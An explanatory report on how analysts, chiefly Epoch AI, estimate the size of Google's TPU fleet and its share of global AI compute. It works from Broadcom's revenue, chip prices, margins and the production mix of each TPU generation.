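# Estimates of Google's TPU fleet and its share of global AI compute

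## What TPUs are and what counting Google's fleet means

Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips that Google designs for training and running artificial intelligence models. Google runs its own products on them and rents them to other companies, but it does not publish how many it has. Outside analysts estimate the number from the capacity of the plants that package the chips, occasional remarks by Google executives, and the revenue of Broadcom, which sells Google most of its TPUs. The number helps indicate who leads in AI, because computing power limits the size of the models a company can train and the number of people it can serve.

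Most of the later sections examine an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so a chip with twice that speed counts as two. TPUs account for almost 4 million of the 5 million, and Epoch AI sees a 90% chance that the true TPU figure is between 3.1 and 4.5 million. The rest is Nvidia hardware that Google bought.

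Google's TPU fleet has grown a good deal since then. Josh You writes in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of about 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's shipments and about half of the TPU capacity that Epoch AI had attributed to Google at the end of 2025. Some of those chips went to the AI developer Anthropic, so not all of them can be added to Google's total.

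### What a TPU does

A neural network spends most of its computation multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). An ordinary processor doing this work spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory and writing results back. The core of a TPU is a matrix multiplication unit, with thousands of small arithmetic circuits arranged in a grid called a systolic array. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the chip reads data once and passes it from circuit to circuit, adding up results along the way without returning to memory at each step. TPUs also work with short numbers of 8 or 16 bits, which take less circuitry to multiply and are precise enough for AI models. This specialized design makes a TPU of little use for work that isn't mainly matrix arithmetic.

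Google connects TPUs through a fast network into groups called pods. A pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, can have up to 9,216 chips. Cloud customers can rent a whole pod or a slice of one.

Training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which the finished model answers users, place different demands on a chip. Training chips tend to have more memory and cost more. Google has therefore often produced two kinds of TPU at once. In the table below, the dates up to Ironwood come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data and show when Google offered each chip to cloud customers as a preview. The eighth-generation dates are announcement dates from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) and *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026).

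| TPU | Preview or announcement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| v4i | Early 2020 | Inference only |
| v4 | May 2022 | Efficient chip for use at large scale |
| v5e | August 2023 | Small, low-cost inference chip |
| v5p | December 2023 | Training |
| v6e (Trillium) | October 2024 | Low-cost successor to v5e, for training and inference |
| v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | Large-scale training and inference |
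| TPU 8t | April 2026 | Large-scale training |
| TPU 8i | April 2026 | Inference and reinforcement learning |
| TPU 8tx | November 2026 | Confidential inference, small-scale training |
| TPU 8i Max | November 2026 | Inference on very long inputs |

These dates are a poor guide to when chips reached Google's data centres. Production usually starts before or around the preview, and for v5e it started several months earlier. The gap is wider for TPU 8i. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that production shipments to Google had begun (Constellation Research, *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*), but Google Cloud's catalogue still listed the chip as "coming soon" in mid-November.

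The distinction between training and inference chips is also loose. Epoch AI groups Ironwood with the training chips, Tan described it as optimized for inference, and Google advertises it for both.

### From design to data centre

Google designs a TPU's architecture, which specifies the chip's units and how they connect. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns the architecture into a physical design, the exact layout of transistors and wires that a factory can produce. Broadcom also manages supply, places the manufacturing orders, and sells the finished TPUs to Google. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported in April 2026 that the two companies had signed a long-term agreement covering future generations of TPUs.

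The orders go to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC makes the processor dies on silicon wafers and mounts them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Each package is then fitted with a circuit board and power delivery, and tested. The finished modules go into servers and the servers into data centres, where Google has to connect them to power, cooling and the network before they can run.

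Google now designs TPUs with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, as well as Broadcom. Tan said in September that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of the "MediaTek version", the 8t. Earlier in the year, NAND Research had reported that Broadcom was working on the 8t and MediaTek on the 8i. Tan's account deserves more weight because it is newer and first-hand. Under either account, an estimate based on Broadcom's revenue will miss the eighth-generation TPUs designed with MediaTek.

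Outsiders can see some steps in this chain much better than others. Google publishes specifications and launch dates for its architectures, but not quantities. As a listed company, Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, and its executives usually say what share came from custom accelerators. Broadcom calls these XPUs, and they include TPUs. Their share was 73% in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, but Broadcom does not say how much of that came from Google.

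TSMC's packaging capacity offers another way to estimate chip output, because few companies compete for it. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and, by value, over 90% of its HBM in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) described packaging as a tighter limit on output than wafer production. An analyst who knows how much CoWoS capacity Broadcom has booked can therefore estimate how many chips that capacity will yield. The bookings are private, so the circulating figures are analysts' estimates.

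Installation leaves the least public evidence. Google reports its capital expenditure but does not consistently separate AI equipment from other spending, and it does not publish a count of TPUs in operation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Estimates for those companies can be checked against these disclosures, but Google has released no comparable figure.

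### Made, delivered, running, owned and used

"How many TPUs does Google have?" can refer to several different quantities, and published figures often slide from one to another.

Chips *made* are those that have come off the production line. Estimates based on packaging capacity come closest to this count. They run ahead of sales because packaged chips still have to go through assembly, testing and shipping.

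*Delivered* chips are those the supplier has handed over and booked as revenue. Epoch AI describes its TPU figures as estimates of production, but they start from Broadcom's revenue, so they count chips when Broadcom sells them and leave out unsold stock. The buyer may be a server assembler rather than the chip's final owner.

Chips count as *running* once they are installed and switched on. Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months after delivery. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that when analysts asked why Broadcom's forecast was not higher, Tan said the company could ship significantly more but had to consider whether the chips would be "deployed on a timely basis".

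In the following sections, "fleet" means the TPUs that Google owns at a given date, whether or not they are running and regardless of who uses them. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial tests, and counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out. It attributed every TPU to Google up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data says that this rule will need another look, because Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Those sales have since begun, so not every TPU delivered now joins Google's fleet.

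Chips *used* by an organization are those whose capacity it can draw on, whether it owns or rents them and regardless of how busy they are.

Suppose Broadcom delivered an Ironwood chip to Google in December 2025, and Google had promised its use to Anthropic under a cloud contract. At the end of the year, the chip was still in storage because the data center was unfinished. It would be included in a count of TPUs that had been made, delivered to Google or owned by Google, but not in a count of TPUs that were running or in use. A few months later, the chip is running and Anthropic uses it, but Google still owns it. If Broadcom had instead sold the chip directly to Anthropic, it would add to the world's total number of TPUs but never be part of Google's fleet.

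Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting TPUs and Nvidia chips together. It assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from purchase to operation, and concludes that about 69% of the stock, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, was running.

A lag of a few months has this much effect because the fleet was growing so fast. According to the same source, Google owned 1.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so its stock grew about 3.7-fold in a year. If growth was steady, that is 38% a quarter, and a company that always runs what it owned one quarter ago would have 1/1.38, or 72%, of its chips in operation. The lag is assumed rather than measured, so the 90% interval for the running fleet is wide, from 2.62 to 4.55 million.

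Several users share the running fleet. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning computing power served Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guessed that Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. These average 46%, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The remainder served outside customers and other Google work such as search and advertising. Crediting DeepMind with all 5 million when comparing AI laboratories would overstate its resources roughly threefold.

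"Chip" can mean a single die or a package containing several. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two processor dies, and Huang's figure of 6 million counted dies, so Epoch AI halved it to get the 3 million above. Google's range now has the same ambiguity because TPU 8i Max puts two chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Converting to H100-equivalents avoids this problem as long as the count and the speed refer to the same unit.

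### Who makes the estimates

Most of the public figures come from four linked Epoch AI datasets. One estimates how many AI chips each designer has sold, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates it to 8 January 2026. Another, from April 2026, divides those chips among the companies that own them. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of what five leading AI developers use. The fourth dataset, described in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, tracks the wafers, packaging and memory that went into the chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI publishes its data and methods, so others can change an assumption and see how the estimates change.

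Epoch AI has also changed its assumptions. According to its *Changelog*, a revision in January 2026 raised the estimate of total TPU computing power by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%, mainly because the new version assumed Google moved to more advanced generations sooner. In March, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own figure. An error of that size in the TPU estimate could go unnoticed until Google publishes a comparable figure.

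Banks and industry research firms produce rival figures, mostly for paying clients, though the press reports some of their work. HSBC has estimated Google's share of Broadcom's custom chip revenue, UBS has estimated Broadcom's profit margin on those chips, and Morgan Stanley has estimated how TSMC's packaging capacity is divided. The research firms SemiAnalysis and Omdia track chip prices and purchases by the large cloud companies.

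Other analysts mainly make forecasts. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) projects shipments of servers with custom chips. The bank Evercore ISI forecasts the value of TPU sales to outside customers, as reported in EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028*. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) compares Google's reported production plans with a count of Nvidia's chips by Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group. Two of these figures can differ without either being wrong, because they use different units (servers, dollars and chips) and because a forecast of output is not a count of existing stock.

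Agreement among these estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs, including Google's share of Broadcom's revenue and the margin on each chip, from the same banks and research firms. A match between Epoch AI's total and that of an analyst whose numbers it uses therefore confirms little.

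## From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending on TPUs

Broadcom does not report how much Google pays it for TPUs, so Epoch AI derives the amount from Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue. That revenue comes from XPUs and from networking products, such as the switches and lasers that link AI chips into clusters. Epoch AI subtracts networking revenue to get XPU revenue, then subtracts what other customers paid for XPUs to get Google's spending on TPUs.

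Google also buys networking products from Broadcom, so it pays Broadcom more than it spends on TPUs. Analysts can't assume a fixed amount of networking per TPU, because Broadcom also sells these products for clusters that use other companies' chips. In June 2026, Tan said these sales were one reason networking had reached almost 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue, according to an earnings call transcript from the software company VectorShift.

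New orders can't be used in place of revenue either. In the quarter that ended on 3 May 2026, Broadcom received more than $30 billion in AI orders but shipped only $10.8 billion worth of products. Tan said that many of the orders were not for immediate delivery, and that customers were ordering early because they also had to arrange power and buildings.

### Spending in 2024 and 2025

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. On earnings calls, its executives have said that XPUs make up roughly 65 to 70% of AI revenue, which gives $8 to 8.5 billion for that year. Google and Meta were the main XPU customers, and Meta disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 to 7.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's estimate of Google's spending.

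This estimate is fairly reliable because Meta's part is small. Some of Meta's $987 million may have paid for networking, in which case subtracting all of it removes too much. But even if Meta had bought no XPUs, Google could not have spent more than about $8.5 billion. Broadcom's and Meta's financial years end about two months apart, which matters little for a sum of this size. The share of XPUs in AI revenue matters more. Each percentage point changes the estimate by $122 million, so the range from 65 to 70% accounts for the whole spread.

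Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Broadcom said XPUs made up 65% of AI revenue in the third quarter, and applying that share to the full year gives $13 billion. Tan said the company had three XPU customers by then, according to StatementDog's English and Chinese transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Epoch AI compared three calculations and settled on about $12 billion for Google, rather than subtracting the other two customers' spending directly.

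One of them uses Google's capital expenditure, which rose by about 75% from 2024 to 2025. If spending on TPUs grew at the same rate, it went from $7–7.5 billion to $12–13 billion. The top of that range is implausible because it would leave nothing for Broadcom's other two XPU customers. Capital expenditure also includes buildings and Nvidia chips, and spending on those may not have grown at the same rate as spending on TPUs.

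Another calculation multiplies Broadcom's XPU revenue by Google's presumed share. A 90% share puts Google's spending at $11.7 billion. Epoch AI supports this share with an HSBC forecast that Google would make up 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026. Because Broadcom was going to add customers in 2026, Google's share in 2025 was probably higher, perhaps 85% or more. An 85% share gives $11.1 billion. For comparison, other analysts' models put Google's spending at between $11 billion and $13 billion.

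The three results agree well, but they are not independent. The capital expenditure check uses information from Google only for growth, and it starts from the 2024 estimate, which came from Broadcom's revenue. The market share calculation multiplies the $13 billion it is meant to test, and the other analysts work from the same earnings reports and calls as Epoch AI. An error in the assumed XPU share could therefore affect all three results and be hard to detect.

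According to Barchart's *5 must read analyst questions from broadcoms q4 earnings call*, Tan predicted that networking would consistently make up 33 to 40% of AI revenue, so the XPU share could be as low as 60%. If Google accounted for 85% of XPU revenue, a 60% XPU share gives $10.2 billion for 2025. Raising the XPU share to 70% and Google's share to 95% gives $13.3 billion. The central estimate of $12 billion is therefore unlikely to be off by much more than 15%, provided that Google's share was close to 90%.

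### Fiscal and calendar quarters

Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, about two months before the calendar year does, so Epoch AI interpolates its TPU counts to assign them to calendar quarters. The simplest way to interpolate is to assume that Broadcom sells the same amount every day of a fiscal quarter.

Take July to September 2026. Those months contain the last 33 days of the fiscal quarter that ended on 2 August and the first 59 days of the next one. AI revenue was $16.7 billion in the earlier quarter, and Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the later one. Each lasted 91 days, so AI revenue for the calendar quarter comes to:

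33/91 × $16.7 billion + 59/91 × $21.7 billion = $20.1 billion

That is a fifth more than Broadcom reported for its own third quarter. Sales are growing so fast that confusing the two calendars creates an error as large as some of the uncertainties in the estimate.

The same adjustment affects the estimate of the fleet at the end of 2025, because chips sold in the last two months of that year count toward Broadcom's fiscal 2026. Sales were rising, so more of the quarter's chips would have shipped in January than constant daily sales would imply. Assuming constant sales therefore slightly overstates how many chips Broadcom shipped before the new year, but only by a few percent of one quarter's sales.

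Unsold stock creates another delay, and a revenue-based estimate leaves it out. Broadcom's inventory nearly doubled from $2.3 billion in November 2025 to $4.5 billion in August 2026 (Broadcom, 2026). The total covers all of its products, but the company said in June that it was building up stock ahead of faster growth in AI chips.

### Why 2026 is harder

In the quarter to 2 August 2026, XPUs made up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion, which is nearly as much XPU revenue as in all of fiscal 2025. XPU revenue was about $6.6 billion in the previous quarter, when networking made up almost 40% of AI revenue. It therefore rose by about 85% in three months, while total AI revenue grew by 54%. Assuming a constant 65% XPU share would have understated the increase in XPU revenue by about 30%.

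Tan told analysts that XPU shipments had grown more than 3.5-fold in a year, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He appears to have meant their value, since XPU revenue grew about 3.6-fold from $3.4 billion a year earlier (65% of AI revenue of about $5.2 billion). The number of chips probably grew more slowly, because Ironwood costs more than most earlier TPUs.

Networking revenue is still easy to subtract in quarters when Broadcom gives the split, but subtracting revenue from other customers has become much harder because Broadcom now has six XPU customers and does not publish what each one pays. During the August quarter it delivered Ironwood "in high volume" to Google and Anthropic, and it also shipped Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip. Tan expected production shipments of Meta's MTIA chip to follow in the next quarter. By June, two customers that Broadcom has not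 named had placed orders worth $6 billion, with deliveries due to begin in late 2026.

These changes make estimates of Google's own purchases less reliable than estimates of all TPUs sold. Both Google and Anthropic buy TPUs, so most of the $12.2 billion in XPU revenue for the August quarter probably came from TPUs. Google's share is much less certain. Google spent $6.1 billion if it accounted for half of that revenue, or $9.8 billion if it accounted for 80%.

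A rough estimate is possible for the full fiscal year, for which Broadcom expects AI revenue of $58 billion. That total includes a forecast of $21.7 billion for the last quarter, which ended on 1 November. Broadcom will report its results on 9 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (30 November 2026). The forecast may be slightly low, since Broadcom had predicted $16 billion for the August quarter and took in $16.7 billion.

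If XPUs made up 65% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and 70 to 73% in the fourth, XPU revenue for the year comes to about $40 billion. If Google accounts for 78% of that, as HSBC forecasts, its spending would be about $31 billion. An estimate of Anthropic's purchases suggests that Google's spending is lower.

Broadcom measures Anthropic's purchases by the power the equipment will draw, and said it was deploying 1 gigawatt of Ironwood for Anthropic in 2026. In September, Tan valued Broadcom's products at $20 to 30 billion per gigawatt. On the June call, an analyst had recalled an earlier figure of $15 to 20 billion. If XPUs account for 70% of the value, 1 gigawatt is $10 to 21 billion of XPU revenue. That leaves $19 to 30 billion from Google and the smaller customers, assuming Broadcom shipped the whole gigawatt within its fiscal year. If some of it shipped after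 1 November, Google's spending would be higher.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 (partly forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI semiconductor revenue | $12.2 billion | About $20 billion | About $58 billion |
| XPU revenue | $8–8.5 billion | About $13 billion | About $40 billion |
| XPU purchases by others | About $1 billion | About $1 billion | At least $10–21 billion |
| Google's spending on TPUs | $7–7.5 billion | About $12 billion | At most $19–30 billion |

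The value per gigawatt is uncertain. Broadcom forecasts AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. On the September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the customers' plans and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. That works out to $11 to 12 billion per gigawatt, about half of Tan's figure. Tan said the gigawatts describe what customers want, while the revenue forecast allows for data centres that will not be ready in time. An estimate of Broadcom's revenue in a given year based on a customer's announced gigawatts could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

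Google's share will also become harder to estimate as it shrinks. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 6 of the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 and 15 of the 20 planned for 2028. Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers share the rest, so Google would have at most about 40% of the planned capacity in 2027 and 25% in 2028, compared with its presumed 90% of XPU revenue in 2025. Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027.

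Subtraction gives unreliable estimates when the amount left over is small compared with the amount subtracted. In 2024, a 10% error in Meta's spending would have changed the estimate for Google by a little over 1%. In 2028, a 10% error in the 15 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI would change the remaining 5 gigawatts by 30%.

Broadcom has given one direct indication of Google's future spending. Tan said Broadcom plans to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year over the next several years under the companies' long-term agreement. Taken literally, that means at least $20 billion a year, which is a useful minimum but too imprecise to replace the subtraction.

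### Chips or complete racks

A server rack holds cables, power equipment and other components besides its TPUs. If Broadcom sold complete racks and counted the whole price as XPU revenue, dividing that revenue by the price of a TPU would overstate the number of chips. If the other components made up 20% of the revenue, for example, the count would be 25% too high.

In September 2025, Tan announced that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks from Broadcom. He later identified the buyer as Anthropic and the product as Ironwood racks, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. VectorShift's summary of the December 2025 call describes the order as a full system sale, in which Broadcom would pass on the cost of parts from other suppliers. Management expected such sales to increase in the second half of 2026 and to lower the company's gross margin, the share of revenue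 left after production costs.

Broadcom's description of its business had changed by June 2026, when an analyst asked whether it was selling racks or chips and Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips." Kirsten Spears, then the chief financial officer, confirmed this. Tan was less categorical in September, when he said that customers asked for computing capacity as chips or, "in some cases, even in the form of racks". That remark was about customers' requests and does not establish that Broadcom had begun to sell racks again.

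Broadcom's margins offer a way to test this. Its semiconductor division had revenue of $20.8 billion in the August quarter and a gross margin of about 67%. (The chief financial officer first gave the margin as 76% and corrected it later in the call.) If $2 billion of that revenue had come from rack parts sold at cost, the division's other products would have earned a margin of 74%, up from about 70% for the whole division in the previous quarter. Such a rise is unlikely, because XPUs made up a larger share of the division's sales, and they have lower margins than its networking products.

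Rack parts therefore probably added much less than $2 billion to revenue in that quarter, if they added anything. The test is weaker if Broadcom charged a markup on the parts. Broadcom's forecast for the following quarter also shows no sign of a large shift to racks. The company expected an overall gross margin of 73%, which implies about 66% for semiconductors if its software margin stayed the same.

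Broadcom's XPU revenue includes the high-bandwidth memory inside each chip package. Thuener attributed part of the fall in gross margin to the growing amount of memory in XPUs. Millward's report that Broadcom does not supply memory to customers is based on a remark by Tan about the separate system memory in servers. An estimate of the price per TPU must include the high-bandwidth memory, or the estimated number of TPUs will be too high.

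### TPUs designed with MediaTek

Broadcom's revenue excludes the TPUs that Google designs with MediaTek, which are the 8t if Tan is right. He added that work on the 8t began before work on the 8i, though the 8i shipped first.

MediaTek's role probably made little difference to estimates up to 2 August 2026. Broadcom had only begun production shipments of the 8i during that quarter, and the 8t was further behind, according to Tan. Broadcom also supplied Ironwood, which made up much of what Google received in that period.

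The omission will matter more once the 8t ships in volume. In June, Tan said that Broadcom would like to win every TPU design but fully expected Google to have "some diversity of sources". He said that Google had committed a very substantial amount of money to Broadcom, but he did not claim that this covers all of Google's TPU purchases. From the eighth generation onwards, an estimate of Google's spending needs a separate figure for MediaTek.

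Google announced the newest versions, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, two months after the September call, so Tan's remarks do not establish who supplies them. Broadcom's revenue may therefore not include them.

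## From spending to the number of chips in each generation

Anyone who knows the average price of a TPU can turn Google's payments to Broadcom, about $12 billion in fiscal 2025, into a number of chips. Neither company publishes prices. Epoch AI therefore estimates what each generation costs Broadcom to produce, adds Broadcom's profit, and averages the resulting prices. The calculation uses two formulas:

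price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

chips = spending / average price

The first formula follows from the definition of gross margin. At a 60% margin, the production cost is 40% of the price, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / 0.4 = $2,500. The average in the second formula weights each generation's price by that generation's share of the chips produced, known as the production mix.

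### What a TPU costs to make

The production cost comes from a bill of materials that covers the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and everything else on the module.

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC sells silicon by the wafer, so a die costs the wafer price divided by the number of working dies on the wafer. That number depends on the size of the die and on the yield, the share of dies without fatal defects. If a $20,000 wafer has 50 working dies, each costs $400, but if only 40 work, each costs $500. Larger dies cost more because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect.

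The $20,000 in this example is from Epoch AI's dataset on chip components, where Epoch uses that price for wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process in every quarter. Actual prices vary with the process variant, order size and contract terms.

Memory cost is the chip's memory capacity multiplied by a price per gigabyte, which Epoch AI estimates at $10 to $20. Because the margin applies to the whole cost, extra memory raises the price by more than Broadcom pays for it. At $15 per gigabyte and a 60% margin, another 100 gigabytes adds $1,500 to the cost of a TPU and $3,750 to its price. The v5p is more expensive than the newer v6e partly because it has much more memory.

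The packaging estimate starts from TSMC's disclosures about its advanced packaging revenue and from reports of how much capacity each customer gets. The last part covers power delivery hardware, the circuit board, and module assembly and testing.

The bill of materials leaves out networking equipment because Broadcom does not count it as XPU revenue. Including it would overstate the cost of each TPU and understate the number of TPUs.

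### Broadcom's margin

For recent generations, Broadcom's margin is a larger source of error than the production cost. Epoch AI's range for the cost of producing an Ironwood chip extends about 9% to either side of its midpoint, while its range for Broadcom's margin is 50 to 65%, centered near 60%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. The same spending would buy 25% more chips at a 50% margin than at 60%, and 12.5% fewer at 65%.

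Broadcom does not report a margin for XPUs, so most of the evidence comes from what its executives tell analysts. In early 2024, Tan said that custom chips "can command margins similar to our corporate gross margin", which was then around 75%. In 2025, the company said repeatedly that XPUs had lower margins than its business as a whole, and it forecast a fall in its overall margin because XPUs were becoming a larger part of AI revenue. When an analyst suggested that custom chips also had lower margins than the rest of the semiconductor division, whose margin was in the mid to high 60s, Tan did not object. UBS estimated the margin on XPUs at 55%.

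On the earnings call for the first fiscal quarter of 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that XPU margins were running at 45 to 50%. He said yields and costs had improved so much that Broadcom's AI business would be "fairly consistent" with its other semiconductors, which had a 68% margin that quarter. Epoch AI interprets this as a margin of 60 to 65%. As chief executive, Tan has an interest in presenting margins favorably, and "fairly consistent" leaves room for a gap of several points, but it would be a strange description of a business with a 45% margin. If the margin were 45%, the same spending would have bought Google 38% more chips than at a 60% margin.

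Broadcom's results for the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026 allow a rough check of Epoch AI's margin range. XPUs brought in about $12.2 billion of the semiconductor division's $20.8 billion in revenue, and the division's gross margin was about 67%. If the division's other products had a margin of 75%, the XPU margin was about 61%. If they had 70% or 80%, it was about 65% or 58%. All three estimates are within Epoch AI's range, but they cover XPUs in general, not just Google's TPUs. Google was by far the largest customer until 2026 and may have negotiated a lower margin than the others, in which case its money bought more chips.

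### Prices by generation

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of production costs and of the prices Google pays.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
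| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

A semiconductor research firm estimated similar prices for three of these chips: $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e. But it estimated $8,000 for Ironwood, a third less than Epoch AI's median. The news site The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000.

The $8,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, selling it for $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31 to 43%, which is lower than the figures Tan rejected. Broadcom would earn a 60% margin at that price only if production cost $3,200. A price of $13,000 implies a margin of 58 to 65%, in line with what Broadcom has said. About $12,000 is therefore the better estimate, though $8,000 could still be correct if the production cost estimate is far off.

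Epoch AI has also applied this method to Nvidia's B200, a chip whose price is better known. It estimated a production cost of about $6,400, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at Nvidia's margin of 75 to 80%. Huang had said the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The midpoint of Epoch AI's range is about a fifth below the midpoint of Huang's, perhaps because Nvidia's margin is higher on the B200 than on its average product. The same error in TPU prices would make the TPU counts nearly a quarter too high, but the outside estimates for the v5e, v5p and v6e give no sign that Epoch AI's TPU prices are too low.

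### Which chips Broadcom was making

Neither Google nor Broadcom reports sales by generation. For each quarter, Epoch AI gives every generation a range of possible shares and scales the shares to add up to 100%. It bases these estimates partly on launch dates and industry reports, but mostly on conversations with TPU experts and analysts.

Launch dates have become more useful because Google now announces its chips earlier. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Google used to announce a TPU only after it had begun deploying the next one, but now announces it as production increases. Production is usually at full volume by the time Google declares a chip generally available.

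Nvidia and AMD take several quarters to move from one chip generation to the next, and make both in the meantime. TPU production seems to follow what Epoch AI calls a "one chip at a time" pattern. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, the line that had been making the v5e switched to the v6e with little overlap. This is probably because Google was the only buyer of TPUs until 2026 and could move all its orders at once, whereas some of Nvidia's many customers keep ordering the older chip.

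The pattern applies separately to the cheaper chips (v4i, v4, v5e and v6e) and to the training chips (v5p and Ironwood). A quarter's mix can therefore include two generations even when neither line is switching to a new one.

Because changeovers are quick, the mix of chips is simple in most quarters, but the date of each changeover matters. An analyst who dates one a quarter too late will assign nearly a whole quarter of that line's production to the wrong chip.

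### An illustration

Suppose Google spent $12.5 billion on TPUs in a year, and that 60% of the chips were v6e, 30% were v5p and 10% were v7. These figures are an illustration and not an estimate for any particular year. With the median prices from the table, the average price is:

0.6 × $4,100 + 0.3 × $6,000 + 0.1 × $12,000 = $5,460

Dividing $12.5 billion by $5,460 gives about 2.29 million chips.

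If the v7 cost $8,000 instead, the average price would fall to $5,060 and the total number of chips would rise to about 2.47 million. Cutting the v7's price by a third raises the total by only 8% because few of the chips are v7s.

The percentages have to be shares of chips, not of spending. If instead 60% of the spending had gone to the v6e, 30% to the v5p and 10% to the v7, Google would have received about 2.56 million chips, 12% more than in the original example. It is not always clear whether a published "mix" gives shares of chips or of spending.

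### Unit counts for 2023 to 2025

In January 2026, Epoch AI published quarterly estimates for each TPU generation. The medians add up to roughly 2 million chips a year in 2024 and 2025, close to the illustration's result.

| TPU (thousands of chips) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i and v4 | 206 | – | – |
| v5e | 796 | 1,451 | 96 |
| v5p | 15 | 522 | 128 |
| v6e | – | 214 | 2,050 |
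| v7 (Ironwood) | – | – | 80 |
| All TPUs | 1.02 million | 2.19 million | 2.35 million |
| Average price | $2,900 | $3,600 | $4,400 |

The 2025 column stops at the end of Broadcom's fiscal year, so it covers only ten months. Adding the last two months of 2024 gives about 2.7 million chips for fiscal 2025, at a cost of just under $12 billion. This is over 400,000 more chips than in the illustration, for slightly less money, because a larger share of them were cheaper models. In the ten months of 2025, 87% of the chips were v6e, at about $4,100 each, and only 9% were the more expensive v5p and v7, compared with 40% in the illustration.

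The number of chips grew more slowly than Google's spending because the average price rose by about half from 2023 to 2025. Most of that increase came from the switch from the v5e to the v6e. Ironwood had little effect before November 2025. It made up 3% of the chips in the 2025 column and 9% of their cost, so pricing Ironwood at $8,000 would raise that column's total by about 3%.

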